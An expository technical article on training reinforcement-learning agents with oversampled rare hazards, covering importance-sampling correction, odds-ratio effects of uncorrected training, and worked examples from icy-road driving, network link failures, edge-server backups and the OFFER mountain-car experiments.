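# Training Agents on Rare Hazards: Correcting for Oversampling or Leaving It Uncorrected

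## Training with hazards at a false frequency

Oversampling makes a rare event more common in an agent's simulated training than in the world where the agent will work. Designers use it for hazards, which are events that are rare in deployment but serious enough to change which behaviour is best, such as ice on a road or a failed link in a computer network. An agent trained only at the real rate may never encounter the hazard before deployment. Raising the rate solves that problem, but the agent learns how common the hazard is from the same experience that teaches it what the hazard does, so it can learn to expect the hazard too often.

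The designer can then reweight or resample the experience so that the agent learns as if hazards occurred at their true frequency (corrected training), or let the agent learn from the altered experience as if it were real (uncorrected training). Uncorrected training tends to make the agent too cautious, so that it gives up more reward to avoid the hazard than the hazard's true frequency and severity justify.

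Most work on the problem uses reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. An agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, and its goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The value function gives the expected future reward from each state under a given policy.

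Algorithms commonly estimate the value function from experience. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward it received to its estimate for the new state, then shifts its estimate for the old state slightly toward that total. Over many steps, the estimate settles near an average of the outcomes, weighted by how often each occurred in training. Training with a hazard at the wrong frequency therefore makes this average wrong.

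In a simulator, the designer can set how often a hazard occurs. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) assume that at each step the environment either follows its normal course, which depends on the agent's action, or jumps with some small probability to a failure state whatever the agent does, as when a gust of wind rolls a robot over. The designer knows the true probability of the jump and can change it in the simulator, but cannot change what happens after a jump or without one. They exclude infrequent events that barely affect the value function.

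### A driver on a road that may be icy

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. They focus on curricula, which are rules for choosing the agent's next training situation. A sensible curriculum will pick icy roads repeatedly while the car still has something to learn there. This may produce what they call an "overly-pessimistic agent", which drives slowly even in fair weather.

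Some invented payoffs show how this comes about. Suppose that a driver must choose a speed before knowing whether the road is icy. Going fast earns 10 without ice and −1,000 with it. Going slowly always earns 8. If the true frequency of ice is p = 0.001, going fast is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99

on average, which beats going slowly by 0.99. The lead shrinks as ice becomes more common. At an ice frequency of x, going fast is worth 10 − 1,010x, and this falls to 8 when x is about 0.00198, or one drive in 505. Above that frequency, slow is best.

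A driver that trains at the true frequency has trouble learning any of this. In 1,000 simulated drives there is a 37% chance of meeting no ice at all, and after such a run going fast appears to be worth a flat 10. According to Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimating the probability of a rare event by plain sampling with a standard error of 10% requires a number of samples equal to 100 divided by that probability. That is 100,000 drives for ice, and 100 billion for an event with a probability of one in a billion. A real car also has to learn how to steer on ice, not just how common ice is, and Jiang and his co-authors point out that a car trained at the true frequency may do well on average and still fail to drive safely when ice appears.

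So the designer raises the training frequency to q = 0.1. The driver now meets ice on every tenth drive. If the designer leaves the experience uncorrected, going fast looks worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −91

and the driver learns to go slowly. In deployment it earns 8 per drive where 8.99 was available, a loss of about 11%. Nor does it take a hundredfold increase to bring this about. Any training frequency above one in 505 has the same effect, and one in 505 is less than double the true rate.

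### Importance sampling and the likelihood ratio

Statisticians have a standard tool for this situation, called importance sampling. The idea is to draw samples from an altered distribution in which the interesting events are common, and then to weight each sample so as to undo the alteration. The altered distribution is the proposal distribution. The weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an outcome in deployment divided by its probability in training. If f(x) is the payoff of outcome x, and p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities in deployment and in training, then

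E_p[f] = E_q[(p/q) f]

where E_p is an average over deployment and E_q an average over training. To see why, write out the right-hand side. Each outcome contributes q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x). The two q(x) terms cancel and leave p(x) f(x), which is exactly what the same outcome contributes to the left-hand side.

In the driver's case an icy drive gets the weight 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and a drive without ice gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. Frank and colleagues use the same two ratios in their algorithm. After weighting, a fast drive counts as −10 on ice and as 11.1 otherwise, and the average over the training drives is

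0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 11.1 = 8.99.

The driver has met a hundred times as much ice as it will meet in deployment and still arrives at the right value.

The cancellation works only if, as Owen states, q(x) is positive wherever p(x) f(x) is not zero. A simulator with no ice violates this condition. Every fast drive there would carry a weight of 0.999 and count as 9.99, and the missing −1 would never appear, however long the training. A simulator with only ice also violates it, because each fast drive would count as −1 and the 9.99 from dry roads would be missing.

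Oversampling with weights also makes the samples much less variable. At the true frequency, the variance of the payoff from a single fast drive is about 1,019, because about one result in a thousand is −1,000 and the rest are 10. With oversampling and weights, the only possible results are −10 and 11.1, and the variance falls to about 40. To tell 8.99 from 8 with a standard error of a third of the gap, the driver needs about 9,400 drives at the true frequency and about 370 at q = 0.1 with weights.

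In the following table, more oversampling lowers the variance at first and then raises it, while the corrected average stays at 8.99.

| Training frequency of ice (q) | Value of going fast, uncorrected | Variance of one fast drive, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the true frequency) | 8.99 | 1,019 |
| 0.002 | 7.98 | 519 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | 120 |
| 0.1 | −91 | 40 |
| 0.5 | −495 | 121 |
| 0.9 | −899 | 918 |

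According to Owen's slides, the best proposal distribution samples each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its payoff. For a fast drive, this product is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 with ice and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 without ice, so the best training frequency for ice is 1/10.99, or about 0.091. If ice is sampled far more often than that, drives without ice become rare in training and carry large weights. At q = 0.99 the variance is about 9,900, nearly ten times the variance with no oversampling.

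The best proposal distribution for one policy can be a poor one for another. Going slowly earns 8 on any road, so a single unweighted drive reveals its value exactly. With the weights for q = 0.1, slow drives count as either 8.88 or 0.08, and their variance rises from zero to about 7. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this noise but adds a small bias. This dependence on the policy creates a circular problem while the agent is still improving, because the designer needs to know the final policy to choose the proposal distribution that would find it most efficiently. *Safe Start* (2026), a study of optimisation under extreme risks, lists a "curse of circularity" among the difficulties of its field. It describes estimating catastrophic events as a long-studied problem and optimising decisions to prevent them as a substantially open one.

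Estimation with a fixed agent has advanced. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used importance sampling to estimate how often AI models produce particular rare outputs, some with a probability of one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings they could verify best, they report that their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for the computation used. Unlike an agent in training, however, the models they measured did not change during the measurement.

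### Putting the correction into training

A designer can build the weight into each update of the value function. Frank and his co-authors multiply the sum of the reward and the new state's estimate by the weight, then shift the old state's estimate toward the result. A designer can instead leave the updates alone and change how often each stored episode enters a training batch. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train robots with this kind of resampling. A small neural network learns to predict which scenarios will end in failure, and its scores steer data collection toward them. The training procedure then draws the collected scenarios in proportion to their likelihood ratios. In the driver's case, each stored dry drive would enter a batch 111 times as often as each icy one.

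Resampling is less exact than the identity behind it. He and colleagues normalise the ratios within a finite store of examples, and they acknowledge that this restores the intended objective only approximately. They mix some ordinary sampling into the proposal so that no scenario has zero probability. Even so, resampling cannot recover a scenario that the collection step never selected. The ratios also multiply over an episode with many steps, so a few episodes can end up with very large weights.

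Oversampling has another drawback that no choice of weights removes. Under a fixed training budget, more practice on ice means less practice on ordinary roads. The same researchers illustrate this with a simple classification task in which one rule covers most cases and ten small regions are exceptions. They built two training pools, each with 10 critical examples and 100 nominal ones. The first pool covered all ten critical regions but drew its nominal examples from a single region. The second drew its critical examples from a single region but covered ten nominal ones. On the nine critical regions missing from the second pool, training on the first pool gave 77.2% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for the second. On nominal cases, the first pool gave only 70.8%, compared with 92.4% for the second. The test involved no robot or likelihood ratios, so it supports only the general point that weights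 can change how much an example counts but cannot supply missing examples.

He et al. deal with this by keeping the original policy and switching to the specialist when the predicted risk is high. They report 59–67% fewer failures than the baseline policies in robot locomotion and manipulation, and 8–25% fewer on benchmarks for robots that follow language instructions. These figures are for the whole procedure, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the frequency correction.

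### Uncorrected training as a change of stakes

Uncorrected training can be described as a mistake about probability or as a change in what is at stake, and a few lines of algebra show that the two descriptions are equivalent.

Let N be a policy's average payoff in episodes without the hazard, and H its average payoff in episodes with it. The policy's true value is (1 − p)N + pH. Uncorrected training ranks policies by (1 − q)N + qH instead. Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number leaves the ranking as it was, so multiply by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The score becomes

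(1 − p)N + p × k × H, where k = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

The factor k is an odds ratio, the odds of the hazard in training divided by its odds in deployment. For the driver it is (0.1/0.9)/(0.001/0.999) = 111. Uncorrected training at q = 0.1 thus ranks policies exactly as training at the true frequency would if all payoffs in icy episodes were 111 times as large. The payoff on ice would then be −111,000 for driving fast and 888 for driving slowly. The expected payoffs over all episodes would be about −101 for driving fast and 8.88 for driving slowly, which gives the same ranking as the −91 and 8 from uncorrected training.

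The multiplication applies to gains as well as losses, so it differs from raising the penalty for a crash. If the driver could earn a bonus on ice, say by towing stranded cars, uncorrected training would inflate the bonus by the same factor. An agent can therefore learn to seek the hazard too often or avoid it too often, depending on the gains and losses involved.

Nobody can tell an inflated frequency from inflated stakes by looking only at the finished policy. Uncorrected training might therefore be defensible when a designer wants some extra weight on ice, either because they think the reward function understates the harm of a crash or because they prefer to judge a policy by its average outcome in the worst fraction of cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). But the factor of 111 follows from a training frequency that the designer probably picked to speed up learning,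 and at q = 0.5 it would have been 999. Writing a larger penalty into the reward makes the designer's judgement explicit and lets them choose the training frequency to suit learning.

Research on classification has used the equivalence deliberately. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) considers classification into two classes when one kind of error is worse than the other. A standard classifier predicts whichever class has a probability above 0.5, but the right threshold depends on the losses from each kind of error. In the driver's case, an unnecessary slow drive loses 2 and a fast drive on ice loses 1,008, so the driver should slow down whenever the probability of ice exceeds 2/(2 + 1,008), or 0.00198, the break-even frequency from before. Elkan proves a formula for changing the proportions of the training examples to account for these losses, so that a standard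 classifier makes the right decisions. For this threshold, the formula requires keeping every icy example and about 1 in 504 dry ones.

Oversampling without correction is a sound technique when a learner's objective doesn't include how bad each error is, but in reinforcement learning the reward already includes this. The driver's reward includes the −1,000, so oversampling hazards without correction counts that penalty a second time through their frequency.

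Elkan was sceptical of the technique even in the setting it was developed for. He argued that changing the balance of examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners, and recommended training on the unaltered data and then using the estimated probabilities to work out the best decision. The algebra above gives the policy that uncorrected training favours when learning goes perfectly. Elkan's argument suggests that a particular algorithm may respond less strongly to the altered frequency.

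### Hidden and observed hazards

Correcting for oversampling doesn't change how a driver with a perfect ice sensor behaves. Going slowly always earns 8, while going fast earns −1,000 on ice and 10 otherwise. Once the driver knows whether there is ice, the better speed doesn't depend on p or q, so the corrected and uncorrected drivers both slow down only for ice. Their estimates of the policy's value still differ (9.998 per drive at the true frequency, 9.8 at the training frequency).

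Jiang and colleagues show that oversampling can change the best policy only where the agent's history of actions and observations fits more than one possible state of affairs. The probability of each state of affairs depends on how common it is and how well it fits the history. If only one fits, its frequency no longer affects the calculation, and from that point on each policy has the same value under the training and deployment distributions. The derivation assumes that training includes every situation that deployment can produce.

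It matters whether a hazard is observed or hidden. A hazard is hidden if, when the agent must act, its observations don't settle whether the hazard is present. This can happen because the environment is random, as with a gust of wind that has yet to blow. It can also happen because checking would take too much time or effort, as it would if the driver had to stop before every bend to test the surface.

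Most real sensors fall between perfect and useless. Suppose the driver's sensor detects 90% of icy roads and gives a false alarm on 5% of dry roads. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of ice after each reading, and the driver should slow down whenever that probability exceeds 0.198%.

| | Ice after an alarm | Ice after no alarm | What the driver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected (ice at 0.001) | 1.8% | 0.011% | Slow on an alarm, otherwise fast |
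| Uncorrected (ice at 0.1) | 67% | 1.2% | Always slow |

At the true frequency, the sensor raises the corrected driver's earnings from 8.99 to about 9.80 per drive. The uncorrected driver still earns 8, because even after a reading of "no ice" its estimated probability of ice is far above the threshold. The gap between the two drivers therefore grows from 0.99 to about 1.80, so better information can increase the loss from failing to correct.

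Whether a sensor removes the bias depends on its accuracy and on how heavily ice is oversampled. A reading of "no ice" divides the odds of ice by 9.5, but oversampling at q = 0.1 multiplies them by 111. The uncorrected driver would speed up after such a reading only if it divided the odds by at least 56. With false alarms still at 5%, the sensor would have to detect a little over 98% of ice. With milder oversampling, at q = 0.01, the original sensor is accurate enough for the uncorrected driver to slow on an alarm and go fast otherwise, as it should. Without a sensor, a driver trained at that frequency would go slowly on every drive. The bias also disappears when the same action is best at both frequencies. For example, if ice really occurred on 3 drives in 1,000, a driver without a sensor should go slowly anyway.

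When an agent forms an explicit probability of ice, the designer can make the correction after training. Elkan proves a second theorem that converts a probability learned at one base rate into the correct probability at another. It assumes that only the base rate changes, so that icy drives look the same in training and deployment, as do dry drives. For the driver, the conversion divides the odds of ice by 111. The 1.2% probability after a reading of "no ice" becomes 0.011%, and the driver speeds up. A policy that chooses a speed directly from camera images has no explicit probability to convert, so the designer has to make the correction during training. Both methods need a figure for p, and an error in that figure causes its own problems.

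## A telecommunications network with rare link failures

Connecting ten cities takes at least nine links. With only nine, each pair of cities has only one route between them, so any link failure cuts some cities off from the rest. Frank and colleagues used a network like this to test a form of corrected training that sets the training frequency automatically.

### The corrected update

Their model mixes two sets of dynamics. When the agent takes action a in state s, the probability that it moves to state s′ is

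P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − p) f(s′ | s, a) + p g(s′ | s)

where f describes normal operation and g describes what follows a rare event. The action appears in f but not in g, because the agent's current action affects neither whether a rare event occurs nor where it leads. Earlier actions can still matter through the state. For example, a network with spare routes loses less traffic when a link fails.

The simulator replaces p with q and leaves f and g alone. The model also keeps the states that follow a rare event separate from the normal ones, so the next state shows which weight to use: p/q after a rare event and (1 − p)/(1 − q) after a normal step. Both f and g cancel out of these ratios, so the designer doesn't need to know either of them. (The published formula tests the current state instead of the next one. This looks like a slip, because the algorithm in Frank's 2009 master's thesis on the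 same method tests the next state.)

In symbols, the weighted update from the previous section adds a small fraction of this temporal-difference error to V(s):

Δ = w × [r + γV(s′)] − V(s)

Here w is the weight, r is the reward, V is the current estimate of the value function, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On average, the weights cancel the change in frequency, so V converges to the value the policy would have in deployment. Frank and his co-authors prove this for value functions stored as a table. For linear approximations, they prove that the method reaches the same estimates as ordinary temporal-difference learning.

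Weighting only the bracket brings back the noise that the weights added to slow drives in the previous section. Multiplying the whole error by w would avoid this noise. The average error would stay the same because the weights average 1. Once the estimate for slow driving reached 8, every slow drive would give an error of zero.

The full algorithm also updates states that the agent visited recently, using a decaying record called an eligibility trace. Each step multiplies the trace by another weight, so the weights compound over a long episode. TD(λ), the baseline in both experiments, uses the same kind of trace but samples rare events at their true rate, so it needs no weights. The parameter λ controls how quickly the trace fades.

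### Setting the training frequency by contribution

The algorithm keeps two running averages for each state. T is p times the average return after a rare event, where the return is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. U is (1 − p) times the average return after a normal step. Together they make up the value of the state, and the training frequency is the rare event's share of their combined size:

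q = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

For the fast driver, T is −1 and U is 9.99, which gives q = 1/10.99, or about 0.091. This is the best training frequency from the previous section, but the algorithm finds it during training, starting at q = 0.5 and adjusting q as its estimates improve. Lower and upper limits on q ensure that both kinds of step keep occurring.

An earlier method, adaptive stochastic approximation (ASA), adjusts every transition probability. In principle, this can remove the variance completely when all rewards are positive, so that a single sample gives the value. But ASA needs the full table of transition probabilities, which a designer with a complex simulator rarely has. Frank and his colleagues can adjust only the frequency of the rare event, so the randomness of normal operation remains. Oversampling can make that part of the estimate worse, because it leaves fewer normal steps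 to learn from. Their method therefore helps only when rare events contribute much more variance than normal steps.

Another limitation is that the rule uses the average return after a rare event, so large gains and large losses can cancel out. If a market shock were equally likely to earn an investor 1,000 or lose them 1,000, T would be close to zero and the algorithm would sample shocks as seldom as its lower limit allowed, even though they caused most of the variance. In the thesis, Frank acknowledges that the approach assumes deterministic rewards and that random rewards may require attention to their variance.

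The correction also depends on knowing p. A network operator might get it from failure records. Frank and his co-authors say an algorithm could learn p from data, but they expect this to be difficult in practice. Any error in p affects the estimated loss from rare events, which roughly doubles if the designer's figure for a small p is twice the true one.

### Two tests with a fixed policy

Both experiments in the 2008 paper measured how quickly the method evaluates a fixed policy. The first used randomly generated Markov chains, systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. Each had ten regular states and one rare state, which the system entered with a probability of 0.001 per step. Moving between regular states earned a reward of about 1, while entering the rare state earned about 10,000. The rare event was therefore beneficial, unlike a hazard, but the weights work the same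 way for both.

Each plotted step for TD(λ) used 2,300 real steps, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event, while the corrected method and ASA used one. Over the 5,000 plotted steps, TD(λ) therefore received 11.5 million transitions and the other two methods received 5,000 each. Averaged over 70 runs, the corrected method and ASA performed almost identically, and both were still more accurate than TD(λ). This suggests that controlling a single frequency was nearly as useful here as controlling every transition.

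The second experiment used the ten-city network. Delivered traffic earned $1,000 a day per unit per mile, while undelivered traffic cost $200,000 an hour per unit per mile. Each link had a 1 in 1,460 chance of failing on any day, so it failed about once every four years on average, and it stayed down for about 12 hours. The policy started with a nine-link tree and added capacity to any link that reached 90% utilisation, but never built new links. Each episode simulated ten years.

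The corrected method's estimate settled within 2,000 episodes. The TD(λ) estimates varied widely over the same period and converged to the same value only on longer runs. Each simulated day required recalculating how to route the traffic, so needing fewer episodes saved a lot of computation. The training frequency took longer to settle than the value. Frank ran the method for 10,000 episodes, by which point it had raised the daily probability of a failure somewhere in the tree from a stated 0.00896 to 0.155. At the higher rate, each link fails about once every 54 days.

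The stated starting figure doesn't match the description of the network. Nine links that each fail with probability 1/1460 a day give

1 − (1459/1460)⁹ ≈ 0.0061

as the chance of at least one failure. The figure of 0.00896 would be right if each link failed once in 1,000 days. If the weights had used 0.00896 while the links really failed at the lower rate, the corrected method would have overstated the expected losses from failures by about 46%. TD(λ) uses no weights and would have converged to a different value. As the two methods agreed, the mistake is probably in the description and not in the experiment.

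Both experiments compared oversampling with correction to no oversampling. They show how much faster learning becomes, but not how much harm oversampling would do without correction, because neither tested it. By the odds-ratio formula from the previous section, uncorrected training at 0.155 would treat payoffs on failure days as roughly 20 times their real size, or 30 times if the true frequency is 0.0061. That would make the tree look much worse than it is and could lead a planner to pay for spare links that weren't worth their cost.

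### When the agent designs the network

Frank's thesis then tests whether the correction helps an agent learn a policy. He added it to SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and gradually shifts the policy toward higher-valued actions. The agent started with no links, and each day it could build one link, upgrade one, or do nothing.

On the ten-city network, the corrected version did almost exactly as well as ordinary SARSA, with only slightly lower variance. Frank attributes this to the agent first learning to build very large networks and then to prune them. These networks had spare routes, so a failed link rarely stopped any traffic, and failures no longer mattered enough to count as rare events under his definition. Oversampling them brought little benefit, even though they had been a serious hazard for the tree.

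The agent's choices also affected how often failures occurred. At the stated rate, twenty links have about a 1.4% chance of at least one failure a day, compared with about 0.6% for nine links. Frank's algorithm for large state spaces uses a single constant p. This assumption is reasonable while the tree stays fixed but weaker when the agent keeps adding links.

### Backups for failing servers

In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extend the method to learning a policy in a setting where failures continue to matter. They study edge computing, in which phones and vehicles send computing jobs to servers at nearby base stations. As a user moves, the network operator can migrate the user's service to a closer server. This shortens delays, but each migration has a cost. If the server hosting the service fails, the job goes undone unless there is a backup on another server. The agent decides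 where to place the service and whether to pay for a backup.

Their main algorithm, ImRE, adds the correction to Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The corrected error is

Δ = w × [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)] − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions b available in the next state. ImRE also adjusts the training frequency by comparing T and U, so q keeps changing as the policy improves. This doesn't undermine the correction, because the training probability of each transition multiplied by its weight equals the true probability, whatever q happens to be. The best policy for deployment therefore remains the target throughout. Siew and her co-authors prove that ImRE converges to it when the values are stored in a table, under standard conditions on the learning rate. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version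 that they use for larger problems. Later versions of the work add multiple users who compete for the same servers.

The experiments used a failure rate of 0.01 per time slot and compared ImRE with three ordinary Q-learning agents:

| Method | Failures during training | Backups available |
|---|---|---|
| ImRE | Oversampled, with correction | Yes |
| NIS | True rate | Yes |
| WBA | True rate | No |
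| RES | None | No |

After training, every agent faced failures at the true rate. With three servers and a failure cost of 4,000, ImRE had the lowest average cost, both overall and when a failure occurred, though its backup storage costs were higher. The neural-network version showed the same pattern with nine servers. A version using linear approximation, trained with nine servers and a failure cost of 15,000, sensibly valued a backup on a different server above one on the same server. In one state, it valued placing the service on server 9 at about −75 with no backup, −81 with a backup on the same server, and −15 with a backup on server 4.

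Only the comparison with NIS isolates the effect of oversampling and correction, because the other two agents couldn't use backups. NIS may struggle because it alternates between overestimating and underestimating the risk. If it used the learning rate of 0.05 that Siew and colleagues report for ImRE, one failure would lower its estimate for an unprotected service by about 200, leaving aside future costs, and less than 10 of that drop would remain after 60 updates without a failure. ImRE gives each failure a smaller weight and sees failures more often, so its estimates are steadier.

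But rarity can't fully explain the baselines' poor results. The researchers report that the baselines learned only "a uniform or random policy" and therefore migrated services too often. This includes RES, which never encountered a failure in training, so the rarity of failures can't explain its poor performance. Its result suggests that the baselines needed more training or better tuning, in which case the comparison overstates ImRE's advantage.

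These experiments also lack an uncorrected agent, and with the costs they use, it might not have behaved very differently from a corrected one. With a failure rate of 0.01 and a cost of 4,000 per failure, an unprotected service loses 40 per slot on average, while the delays in the simulation range from 2 to 10. If a backup costs less than 40 per slot, it is worthwhile even at the true failure frequency, so an uncorrected agent would also be right to use one. Correction would matter more for a less severe failure, where a backup is worthwhile only at the training frequency.

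Siew and her colleagues also offer a procedure, RiTA, that serves users with different attitudes to risk without training a new policy for each. In each time slot, RiTA follows the RES policy with a probability equal to the user's risk tolerance, a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise follows the corrected policy. A higher tolerance raises costs during failures, as expected, but it also raises the average cost overall, so accepting more risk saves users nothing on average.

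At a tolerance of zero, RiTA follows the corrected policy, which minimises average cost at the true failure rate. This is the most cautious setting available, but it is only risk-neutral. A hospital willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid an outage cannot get extra protection by adjusting the tolerance. It would need a higher failure cost in the reward, or an objective such as CVaR that gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

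## A mountain car with a rare, heavily penalised event

The methods in the previous section need a designer who knows which event is the hazard and can set its frequency directly. But a designer may know that some winds crash a simulated helicopter without knowing which simulator settings produce those winds, or whether they matter enough to change how the helicopter should fly. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017), short for off-environment reinforcement learning, presents a form of corrected training that searches for the hazard automatically. The designer supplies a simulator with adjustable settings, such as wind speed or friction, and the true distribution of those settings. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts both the policy and the proposal distribution.

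### Weighting the policy gradient

OFFER adjusts the policy directly. The policy is a formula with parameters θ that gives a probability for each action, and after each episode the algorithm shifts θ so that actions that turned out well become more likely. The direction of the shift is an estimate of the policy gradient:

G = Σ γᵗ × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × uₜ

The sum runs over the steps t of the episode. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, ∇log π is the direction to move θ to raise that probability, and uₜ measures how much better than expected the rest of the episode went. At the true frequencies, the average of G is the direction in which expected return rises fastest.

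If the episodes come from a proposal distribution, OFFER multiplies G by the likelihood ratio of the whole episode:

w = Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where Π means that the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together, along with a similar ratio for the starting state. The policy's action probabilities are the same in training and deployment, so they cancel. The average of wG equals the gradient at the true frequencies, whatever the proposal.

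### Choosing the proposal

Many proposals give the right average, but the variance of the estimate differs between them. OFFER adjusts the simulator settings to reduce the sum of the variances of wG's components. Since the average of wG is the same under every proposal, this is equivalent to reducing its average squared size.

For a single event that either happens in an episode or doesn't, this quantity is

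p²R²/q + (1 − p)²N²/(1 − q)

where R and N are the typical (root-mean-square) sizes of G in episodes with and without the event. It is smallest when

q/(1 − q) = pR / [(1 − p)N]

Suppose p = 0.01 and gradients are 1,000 times as large when the event happens. The best training frequency for the event is then 10/10.99, or about 0.91. This calculation resembles the rule Frank and colleagues used for value functions, but it uses the size of the gradient instead of the average return. Gains and losses can't cancel out as they can under that rule, because the gradients are squared.

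Because R and N are unknown in advance, OFFER estimates from each episode how a small change in the settings would affect the variance, and adjusts the settings accordingly. One episode gives a very noisy estimate, so Ciosek and Whiteson use Adam, a standard optimiser that smooths the estimates across episodes.

### Separate learning rates

Multiplying every reward by 1,000 would make the gradients 1,000 times as large, so the learning rate would have to shrink to compensate. Ciosek and Whiteson point out that a rare event with large penalties creates this problem within a single task, because some parameters may matter only when the event happens and others only when it doesn't. In the example above, the first group would have an average gradient about ten times as large as the second, even after weighting (0.01 × 1,000 against 0.99 × 1), so a learning rate that suits one group would be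 too large or too small for the other.

They solve this with a simplified version of Newton's method that divides each component of the gradient by a running average of the corresponding second derivative. The gradient and the second derivative both scale with the rewards, so the scale cancels and each parameter gets a suitable step size. Adam would also adapt the step sizes, but its updates aren't proportional to the gradient, so minimising the gradient's variance would no longer minimise the variance of the updates.

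### What the convergence result assumes

Ciosek and Whiteson prove that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change can improve. The proof needs nine assumptions. Several are standard conditions on the learning rate and the smoothness of the objective, but others are more demanding. The proposal must give every outcome a probability above zero. The gradient estimates must have bounded moments, so that extreme values are not too large or too common. The objective must also be convex in some region around the optimum, and the policy must stay inside that region throughout training. The theorem therefore applies only when the policy is already near a good one, and does not guarantee that OFFER will get that close.

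Within those limits, the result holds for any proposal. A poor one slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up.

### The mountain-car experiments

In the standard mountain-car task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. Ciosek and Whiteson added an event that happens in 1% of episodes. The event shifts the landscape to the right, which changes when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and multiplies all penalties by 1,000. The simulator determines at the start of each episode whether the event will happen. Ciosek and Whiteson compared OFFER with the same policy-gradient method trained at the event's true frequency. They scored both at the true frequency and averaged the results over 48 runs.

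In the first version, the policy had separate parameters for normal episodes and for episodes with the event. The baseline learned to drive in normal episodes, but its average penalty hardly improved because these episodes contributed little to the total. If both kinds of episode had equal penalties before the multiplication, the event would account for 91% of the expected penalty. OFFER raised the event's training frequency to about 0.8 and did far better overall, although it learned more slowly in normal episodes, which made up only about a fifth of its training episodes.

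In the second version, the policy used the same parameters for both kinds of episode and couldn't observe which kind it was in. OFFER settled at a training frequency of about 0.9 and again did much better than the baseline. It improved more slowly at first in normal episodes but soon caught up, because what it learned about the event carried over through the shared parameters.

Whether the two kinds of episode have separate or shared parameters matters more than the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. With separate parameters, the event is an observed hazard, and the agent can choose the best parameters for each kind of episode independently of the other and of p. The event is a hidden hazard when the parameters are shared. A change to θ that helps in one kind of episode can then hurt in the other, and the best compromise depends on p.

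Correction matters a great deal in the second version because the penalties are so large. At the true frequency, episodes with the event count in total about 10 times as much as normal ones (0.01 × 1,000 against 0.99). Without correction, at q = 0.9, they would count 9,000 times as much (0.9 × 1,000 against 0.1), and the agent's performance in normal episodes would have almost no effect on training, even though 99% of episodes are normal at the true frequency.

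In the first version, the correction has almost no effect. Every episode with the event carries the same weight, which multiplies both the gradient and the second derivative for the event's parameters, so it cancels when OFFER divides one by the other. At a fixed training frequency, OFFER would make the same updates with or without the weights. The experiments didn't include an uncorrected agent, so they don't show how the shared-parameter version would have performed without the weights.

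A third version tested whether OFFER could find the hazard. Four settings controlled the simulator, and the hazard occurred only if two of them were triggered together. The other two had milder effects, making the road slippery or the controls jittery. OFFER learned to raise the probability of both triggers, while the final values of the other two settings varied between runs. OFFER also beat the baseline in this version.

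Ciosek and Whiteson also simulated a robot arm with three joints that had to reach a target. A wall was usually far from the arm but occasionally close, and hitting it brought a large penalty. OFFER learned to avoid the wall even when it was close, while the baseline failed to solve the task. The scores again reflect the true frequency of the close wall, so an arm that gave up too much accuracy to avoid the wall would have scored worse.

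### When a hazard can occur at every step

The mountain car needs only one likelihood ratio per episode, because the event is either present for the whole episode or absent. At a training frequency of 0.9, an episode's weight is 0.011 with the event and 9.9 without it. When a hazard can occur at any moment, like a gust of wind or a patch of ice, OFFER's weight includes a ratio for every step.

If a hazard has a true frequency of p = 0.001 per step and a training frequency of q = 0.1, each step without the hazard multiplies the weight by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. An episode of 100 steps without the hazard therefore has a weight of 1.11¹⁰⁰, or about 34,000. The probability of such an episode in training is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A million training episodes would include about 27 of them, which would have to represent the 90% of deployed episodes in which the hazard never occurs. A typical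 training episode has ten hazards and a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, so it contributes practically nothing.

Effective sample size measures this kind of loss. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of samples from the true distribution that would give an estimate as accurate as the weighted one. Because it is hard to compute exactly, statisticians commonly use an approximation:

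ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is N if all N weights are equal, and close to 1 if one sample has nearly all the weight. For large N, it approaches N divided by the average squared weight. In this example, that average is 1.109 for one step and 1.109 to the power of T for an episode of T steps.

| Steps per episode | Training episodes with no hazard | Weight of such an episode | Effective sample size of a million episodes |
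|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.11 | 902,000 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.84 | 356,000 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 185 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 34,000 | 32 |

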